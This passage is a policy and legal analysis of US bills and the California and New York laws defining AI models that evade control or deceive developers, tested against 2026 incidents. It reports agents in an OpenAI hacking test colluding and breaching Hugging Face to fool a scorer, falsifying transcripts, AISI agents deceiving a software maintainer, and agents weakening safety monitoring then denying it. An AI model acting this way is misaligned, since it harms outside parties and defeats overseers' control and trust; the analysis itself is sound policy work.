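Hawley returned to the subject on 30 September 2026, when he chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing subtitled "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Altman, who had testified in 2023, declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only on the Friday before the hearing (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

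Two of the witnesses led organisations that test models for the behaviour in the senators' definitions. Chris Painter of METR discussed how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and tried to hide that they were cheating on a test. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said that models were already "scheming", by which he meant knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. A senator asked when AI systems would start communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a language that was not quite English.

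Hobbhahn wanted independent tests throughout a model's development, and rules to keep its reasoning readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed a later stage, when companies would put AI systems in charge of building their successors. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described a person who used AI to attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI tried thousands of password combinations, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was making familiar attacks faster and easier, and his example did not depend on the AI having goals of its own.

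The senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause", and fellow Republican Rick Scott also stressed competition. Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

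Gallego gave a good answer, but to a slightly different question. Ernst and Peters feared that China would keep making its models more capable, and a government can do that while keeping them under strict control at home. But if models do escape control as they improve, China would have its own reasons to slow down, and the race would look less inevitable. In the press reports, the senators on both sides also relied on informal beliefs, arguing from general impressions of the Chinese government without citing any evidence of what Beijing was planning.

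Hawley and Blumenthal had changed their case for their bill by then. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes a letter in which they asked for a vote because "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer networks. This belief was based on evidence, but the senators had written their definitions about ten months before the Hugging Face incident, so the belief can explain only why they pressed for a vote in 2026.

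### What the bills of 2026 assume

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan are promoting, includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user among the causes of catastrophic risk. The risk must be that more than 50 people will die or be seriously injured, or that property damage will exceed $1 billion, in a single incident. Anthropic has since circulated its own draft.

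The bill's list of incidents that companies must report is broader. It includes "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill does not define, and sets no minimum level of harm for it. It also includes a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, in wording close to California's SB 53. Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. The very largest would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate, including for models they use only internally.

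The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it would let the government raise that threshold but not lower it. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a compute threshold might have to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms. If he was right, the bill could gradually miss models as dangerous as those it would cover today.

Two other House bills have names more dramatic than their contents. One, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's "kill switch" bill, would require a way for people to shut a model down. It resembles Russell's 2023 proposal, though nothing on record connects the two. People can want an off switch without believing that a machine will resist it, since factories have had emergency stop buttons for generations. The belief does affect the design, because a switch that depends on the model's cooperation would be useless against a model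 that resisted.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, makes an even weaker assumption. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the sponsors complain that hospitals, utilities and agencies often don't know which AI agents are running on their networks or who built them. Employees may have started some, and others come with outside suppliers' software. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and cutting off agents. Gottheimer compared this to a driver's licence. An agent can be "rogue" in this sense even if it is doing exactly what an employee told it to.

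Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill makes sense only if superintelligence is too dangerous to build under any supervision. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. That month Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

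| Bill | Main requirement | What it assumes about models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Government testing before release | They may hide their objectives and subvert shutdown | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Audits, outside assessment, incident reports | They may evade control or deceive their developer | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
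| "Kill switch" bill (Lieu, Moran) | A shutdown switch that people can operate | Somebody may need to stop one quickly | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Standards for tracking and cutting off agents | They may run on a network without its owner's knowledge | Introduced in the House, September 2026 |
| Liability bill (Hawley, Murphy) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Nothing about their aims | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026 |
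| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A ban and a pause | Superintelligence is too dangerous to build | Introduced September 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Trump's "hoax" and Johnson's case for restraint

On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote in a Truth Social post, linked in Solender's article, that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He also wrote that China's president had promised not to stand in AI's way, that Google wanted to build in Finland because of American permitting rules, and that data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development ever. These are reasons to want AI to succeed, but Trump offered no evidence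 about what models can or cannot do, including whether one might escape control, so his belief is as informal as the one he was attacking.

Trump's one argument about the people giving the warnings was to ask when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He found this suspicious. Senator Dick Durbin had called it historic in May 2023, when he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. But if strict rules would ruin these companies, their leaders have a lot to lose by asking for them, which is a reason to take the leaders more seriously. Trump's suspicion would make more sense if the rules hurt small competitors and spared the companies asking for them.

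Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a milder position. He told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. That is a claim about the harm regulation can do, and someone who feared loss of control could agree with it. His position mattered more for the bills than Trump's post did, because the Speaker largely controls what the House votes on. He signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections.

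The administration's actions have been less dismissive than the president's language. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a government research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. Two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump met AI executives, who signed a commitment to "layers of controls and audits". He called the commitment "morally binding". The White House announced it together with an executive order, described as a "super intelligence" order in a headline on the page of Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Trump may think a takeover is a fantasy and still see ordinary security reasons for controls. He may also have wanted to reassure voters without binding the companies by law.

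### Liability without motives

Hawley's latest bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would hold the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, without taking up the argument about what models want. When Hawley announced the plan, he said that companies would be held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he told the September hearing. Lindsey Graham made the same comparison in May 2023, when he reminded Altman that people can sue the maker of a ladder that doesn't work.

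Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to free up storage space, and the agent gets into a supplier's server and deletes its patient records. Under S. 2938, officials would have to decide whether the agent had exceeded its intended scope or pursued unintended goals. The first is easy to establish, but the second is hard. Under strict liability, the supplier's lawyer would only have to show that the agent caused the damage and who was legally responsible for it. Courts have long treated the owners of tigers this way, without considering the animal's intent.

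Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking and other criminal laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. The agent has no legal intent, and its developer may never have heard of the supplier. Ohm thought that existing consumer protection and negligence law could already cover some cases, but he urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The day before the hearing, a non-profit had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

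Beliefs about AI agency could still affect such cases through the word "reckless". A company is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and ignores it, so a claimant would want to show that the developer had reason to expect its agents to break out. The company's own safety tests would be excellent evidence, which could discourage companies from testing unless the law also required tests or imposed strict liability.

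A person who agrees with Trump that an AI takeover is a hoax can support such a law, since it only requires companies to pay for the harm their products cause, but it will seem too weak to anyone who agrees with Bengio. Courts award damages after the harm, and only if somebody can trace the harm to a company that is able to pay. An agent that deletes the logs makes the harm more difficult to trace, and no company could compensate everyone for the kind of catastrophe that Blumenthal described in 2023.

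## California and New York: a model's conduct defined in law

Congress has not passed any of its bills on models that escape or deceive people, but California and New York have both passed laws that describe such conduct. Legislators in the two states used much of the same wording between 2024 and 2026. Over that time, their descriptions of what a model might do became more specific, while the duties they imposed on companies became lighter.

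### SB 1047 and the imaginary human

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, describes a model acting on its own in two places, one of which is its list of "critical harms". The list includes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and whose conduct "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime" requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

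The drafters needed this imaginary human because such crimes depend on a state of mind, which an AI agent does not legally have. In June 2024 the bill still referred to a human "with the requisite mental state", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Under that wording, officials would have assumed the guilty mind and compared only the acts. The final text omits those words, so a company could have argued that a human who did the same thing by mistake would have committed no crime either. A court might well have rejected that argument, because it would have left the clause covering almost nothing.

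The bill also required developers to report certain incidents, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The wording describes autonomy better than control-seeking. If a customer asks an agent to cut a firm's server costs and it switches off the security monitoring to save money, the clause might miss the incident because the agent is arguably still acting at the user's request.

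SB 1047 would have used these definitions to impose heavy duties on developers. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, pay for a yearly independent audit from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm.

### Supporters and opponents of SB 1047

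In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they proposed it or helped to write it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. The committee's staff quoted that statement and much of the letter calling for a pause, and named their best-known signatories. They also acknowledged that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so their case for preparing against extreme risks relied heavily on who was worried.

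Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it in Fortune in August 2024, arguing that it would punish developers for other people's misuse and that the shutdown duty would discourage open-source work. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had funded Li's start-up. Meta also feared liability for models it gave away, and OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. These objections had little to do with whether a model might act on its own.

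In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to let the state punish companies mainly after harm had occurred. The final bill has no such division, and it requires "reasonable care" where the June version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill's description of autonomous behaviour hardly changed during these negotiations.

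The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers could not shut down copies of a model that others had downloaded. The committee responded by limiting the shutdown duty to models under a developer's control. The Chamber also objected that developers had to claim an exemption for models without dangerous capabilities before training a model, when they could not yet test it. The committee agreed, but abolished the exemption instead of revising it.

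### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced passages of his veto message a year later. In them, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not dispute the bill's account of how a model might behave in the passages reproduced.

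He then appointed a working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In its final report of 17 June 2025, the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It also wrote that sufficiently capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives, including circumventing oversight mechanisms". Li had opposed SB 1047, but her group's report contains a stronger claim about deceptive models than any in that bill's definitions.

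Three weeks later, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, required developers to explain how they would manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The committee's staff quoted the group's sentence to explain why the bill covered internal use, and the sponsors told the committee that this requirement mirrored the report. The evidence of expert influence here is among the strongest for any control clause, because the wording, timing and stated reasons all match.

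The group advised against using a developer's size to decide which companies to cover, but SB 53 has a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. Newsom signed it even though it had the feature he had criticised in SB 1047, after Wiener had left out the duties on shutdown, audits and reasonable care. The report may have given Newsom the empirical basis he wanted, but the lighter duties probably mattered at least as much.

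The legislature also had better evidence by 2025. In the September analysis, the committee's staff described a model that copied itself over its planned replacement, models that cheated at chess by hacking their opponent, and a Claude model that threatened to blackmail an engineer. The staff acknowledged that all three happened in experiments and that experts disagreed considerably about the danger. They also retold the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker, without mentioning that GPT-4 had failed the wider replication test. They used fiction, Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice and Disney's *Fantasia*, only to illustrate how a system can follow its instructions too literally.

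### Evading control under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
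- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The third item is separate from the second, so the model need not do anything resembling a crime. But a model that copied itself to a rented server and did nothing else would have evaded control without causing the required harm. The company would still have to consider whether such a copy could foreseeably contribute to a disaster.

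SB 53 refers to a model evading the control of its developer or user, but defines neither "evading" nor "control". Because the clause says "or", escaping either one is enough. An agent that ignored a customer's order to stop would have evaded its user, even if the developer could still shut it off. If a thief stole a model and it obeyed the thief, the developer would have lost control, but the model would not have evaded anyone. The clause therefore concerns the model's own conduct, though it does not necessarily require the model to have a goal. A court might have to decide whether a model with a broken stop command is evading control or just malfunctioning.

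The law also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful federal activity. Harm that a model causes together with other software counts only if the model contributed materially.

### Deceiving the developer

SB 53 requires developers to report a model if it uses "deceptive techniques" against them "to subvert the controls or monitoring" they have set up. For example, a developer might let its own model repair code overnight while another program logs the model's actions. The model might then skip a security check and add a false log entry showing that the check succeeded.

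The model has deceived its developer in a way that weakens the monitoring. The clause would not apply if the model had lied only to a customer, or if it had given the developer an invented footnote, which has nothing to do with monitoring.

The company must then decide whether the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the hardest condition to apply. One false entry about a minor check probably does not, but it might if it showed that the model could hide an attack on a power grid in the same way. This kind of incident is the only one of the four reportable under SB 53 that requires no actual harm.

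The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If the company had set up the failing check to see whether the model would lie about it, the company would not have to report the lie. The exception would not apply if the company was only measuring how fast the model could write code.

The exception makes sense because otherwise the companies that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report. But it also means that the experiments the committee's staff cited probably wouldn't have produced any reportable incidents. The public may still learn of such results, since large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

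The phrase "to subvert" normally describes a purpose, so it creates the same difficulty as the criminal comparison in SB 1047. On a strict reading, the state would have to show that the model meant to undermine the monitoring. The model's written reasoning might help, but it is not a reliable record of why the model acted.

A more workable reading would define deception by its effects and when it occurs. Investigators could repeat the overnight job many times, sometimes telling the model that nobody will read the log. If the model falsified the log only when it hadn't been told this, random error would be a poor explanation. The EU's Code of Practice goes further and defines deception entirely by its effects. SB 53's mention of "techniques" suggests a narrower definition, which would exclude an honest mistake in a log even if it misled people.

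California also has less need to prove intent than a criminal court would, because its law concerns whether the company should have reported what it saw rather than the model's guilt. A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but only large ones can be fined for failing to report.

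### What changed during the summer of 2025

The California Assembly committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), includes a marked-up draft, so readers can trace each control clause into the final law.

| Subject | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Evading control | A "dangerous capability" | Kept, as something the model does in an incident |
| Acting alone | Listed crimes with "limited human intervention" | Narrowed to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
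| Theft or escape of a model's files | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Reportable outside a test | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Crossing a danger threshold | Reportable the first time | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Companies disclose whether they can do it | Dropped |
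| Independent audits | From 2030 | Dropped |

Some of these changes match requests from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They had objected to the phrase "limited human intervention" and to three overlapping definitions of danger. They also persuaded legislators to drop contractors from the whistleblower protections, accept existing model documentation as a transparency report, and remove the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. They did not get a 60-day period to correct violations. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, called evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk, but legislators kept the clause.

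The increase in the revenue threshold is harder to trace to a request. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the law to focus on a model's danger rather than its developer's size, yet the higher threshold still depends on size. The committee did not say who had asked for the increase. The original figure of $100 million had appeared in a transparency proposal that Anthropic published in July.

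Legislators also toned down their account of the evidence. In the July draft, they found "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, but in the final law they wrote that "there is concern" that it could. No one publicly explained the change. The new wording makes California's belief look more informal than it was, because the committee had set out its evidence at length.

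Anthropic supported SB 53. The committee's September list of supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI, Meta or the large venture capital firms, though Meta belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom in a letter to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law gave OpenAI part of what it wanted by letting the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

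### New York's borrowed definitions

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, kept much of SB 1047 after Newsom's veto. It repeated the earlier bill's phrase about behaviour "other than at the request of a user" and its comparison with a human criminal. It prohibited companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the act's two sponsors, cited the International AI Safety Report's warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI" in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*.

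New York's legislators added a duty to test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user". They passed the bill in June 2025, and SB 53 contained the same phrase by 8 July. California's staff compared the two bills in their analysis, so they may have taken the phrase from New York, though an outside group could have suggested it to both states.

The same staff also cited the RAISE Act's audit requirement as a reason to add one to SB 53. California briefly adopted one, but New York had already dropped its own from the version it passed.

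Hinton and Bengio supported the RAISE Act, while Andreessen Horowitz and other investors opposed it. In November 2025, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would campaign against Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the act who was running for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, as Davis Polk explains. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, though the sponsors wanted stronger rules.

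The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and adopts the clauses on control and deception in California's SB 53 word for word. It also replaces a definition of AI based on "human-defined objectives" with California's, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". The amended act describes deceptive models more explicitly than the original did, but the same negotiation also removed the ban on deploying dangerous models.

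| | SB 1047, vetoed | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour nobody requested | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | The same | No such clause | No such clause |
| Evading control | Covers "escape" of a model's files | Adds testing for evasion | Part of catastrophic risk | The same as SB 53 |
| Deceiving the developer | No such clause | No such clause | Reportable | Reportable |
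| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York remains stricter in some respects. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must help fund the office that administers the law.

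### Why the duties met more resistance

A definition of dangerous conduct places little burden on a company until a duty depends on it. An executive who thinks deceptive models are a fantasy can promise to report one and expect never to do so. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a developer whose model had $100 million in compute costs could have been fined $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

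Companies already faced some liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that existing state law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 would have made this vague duty easier to enforce by requiring each company to write down its precautions, hire an auditor to check them and give the attorney general access to the audit report. Those documents would have been useful evidence against a company that took too little care.

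The shutdown duty threatened the business of companies that publish their models, because they cannot recall every copy. Legislators had mostly solved this problem by June 2024, when they limited the duty to models under a developer's control. California's 2025 draft required companies only to say whether they could shut their models down, and the final law dropped that requirement too.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote to the committee again in September 2025, complaining about the focus on large developers, responsibility for models that others had modified, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. In the parts of the letter that the committee reproduced, they did not object to the clauses on evasion or deception. They had contested definitions in July, but mostly where broad wording would have created more work or more reports.

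Another explanation is that some companies took these dangers seriously and already tested for them. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" it and its main competitors already followed. It feared that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut their safety programmes. It also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. A company could sincerely fear deceptive models and still prefer a law that required little beyond what it already did.

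### The laws' current force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Hochul signed New York's amendments on 27 March 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before Newsom signed SB 53. President Trump issued an executive order to limit state regulation of AI shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws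 in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years, but Congress has not enacted it. The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors drew from that draft, has clauses on evasion and deception that closely match those in SB 53. A federal law could therefore override California's and New York's rules while keeping their description of how a model might misbehave.

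## How the definitions fit what AI agents have done

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 described models that escape control or deceive their developers when the evidence for such behavior came mostly from experiments. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The EU's definition of loss of control fits this incident fairly well, but California's definitions fit it badly, mainly because nobody died or was injured.

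### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI ran the test without many of its usual safeguards to see the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet.

Chris Painter of METR told the Senate in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, Liu reports. Roughly 1,200 of them shared a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number launched at "tens of thousands" but otherwise gives the same figures. About 7% of the agents therefore joined the attack if Painter's total is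 right, and a smaller share if the report's is. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then returned to OpenAI's network, where they had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

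The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, and their written reasoning does not describe a plan to escape. Many of them had tasks that no one could solve as instructed. They soon worked out the hidden data by another route, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had found the data. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they had.

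Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 that METR counted as active on the board joined in.

### OpenAI's explanation

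OpenAI names four patterns in the models' behavior: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It found that cheating and unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

OpenAI also blames its own inadequate precautions. In later tests, running models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The company already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but had not used it on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

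OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Investigators from METR worked with Redwood Research, another safety group, and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They confirmed that impossible tasks and messages from other agents had influenced the attack, but did not examine how the behavior arose in training. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that they could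 not rule out it misled them.

### The British test and other cases

On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

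No agent escaped in this test, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's staff think the agents acted this way to complete the task. Faulty instructions had led some to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

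At first AISI could not tell whether the agents had thought the exercise was fictional. In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not make the model attack less often, although when asked separately it often described such an attack as harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

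Confusion better explains four other incidents, in which Claude models reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, according to Fortune. Agents also wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, partly to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The false denial is closer to what the drafters of control clauses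 feared than anything known about the Hugging Face attack is.

### The incident under the EU Code

Under the Code, people lose control of a model when they lose any one of the abilities to reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

| Condition | What happened | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the model | Agents ignored the limits of their task from 8 to 19 July | Yes |
| Modifying it | OpenAI reports no interference with changes to the model | Apparently not |
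| Shutting it down | OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July and later deactivated the internal model | No, once staff knew |
| Possible source: misalignment with human intentions | Agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task | Yes |
| Possible source: deception | Agents falsified parts of some transcripts | Probably |
| Possible source: power-seeking | Agents collected credentials and access for the group | Arguably |
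| Possible source: resistance to goal modification, or self-replication | Neither OpenAI nor METR reports any | No evidence |

The instructions told OpenAI's agents to use only the specified flaw, but the agents discussed this limit at length and worked to get round it. This was more than a failure by OpenAI to watch its agents, because people could not reliably direct them even with clear instructions.

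Shutdown is harder to assess, because nobody knows whether the agents would have resisted it. By 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster, which might have let them resist. Many of the attackers had stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR's investigators do not know why. If OpenAI's staff or software stopped them deliberately, the company had more control than its account suggests, but a crash would not be evidence of control or the lack of it.

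The Code's glossary describes deception as producing false beliefs "in others". METR examined transcripts of small trials and found falsified entries in about 7% of them. When agents explained why they wanted to tamper with transcripts, the reason they gave was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The Code does not specify whether "others" includes software.

Even a perfect match would not prove that OpenAI had broken its commitments, because the Code defines a risk that companies must assess, not an offence. To judge that, we would need to know what OpenAI's risk assessment contained before the test. If OpenAI had considered that agents might break out of an evaluation and had reasonable grounds to think its isolation would hold, it would have a much better defence than if it had never considered the possibility.

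### The incident under SB 53

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control, and reportable incidents to include a model deceiving its developer.

| Condition | What happened | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model took more than 10^26 operations to train | OpenAI compares the internal model's scale with GPT-5.6 Sol's but gives no figure | Unknown |
| It evades control, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Agents did both | Probably |
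| There is a foreseeable and material risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No such harm has come to light | Unclear, since a risk is enough |
| It uses deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents falsified records of their own actions | Arguably |
| It does so to subvert controls or monitoring | The target was a scorer | Disputable |
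| It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception | Probably |
| The deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" | Unclear |

SB 53 also makes "loss of control" reportable, but only if it causes death or injury, so this clause does not cover the Hugging Face incident. The July 2025 draft covered property damage too, so California could have argued under that version that the cost of repairing the company's systems was enough.

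Under the remaining clause, on deception, OpenAI could argue that a scorer marks an agent's work but does not control or monitor the agent. California could reply that the agents expected the scorer to look for cheating, which is a form of monitoring. The state would have the better argument on this point, but it would still have to show that a few small falsifications had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's statement that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents" would help the state, though it refers to the whole incident and not to the falsified records.

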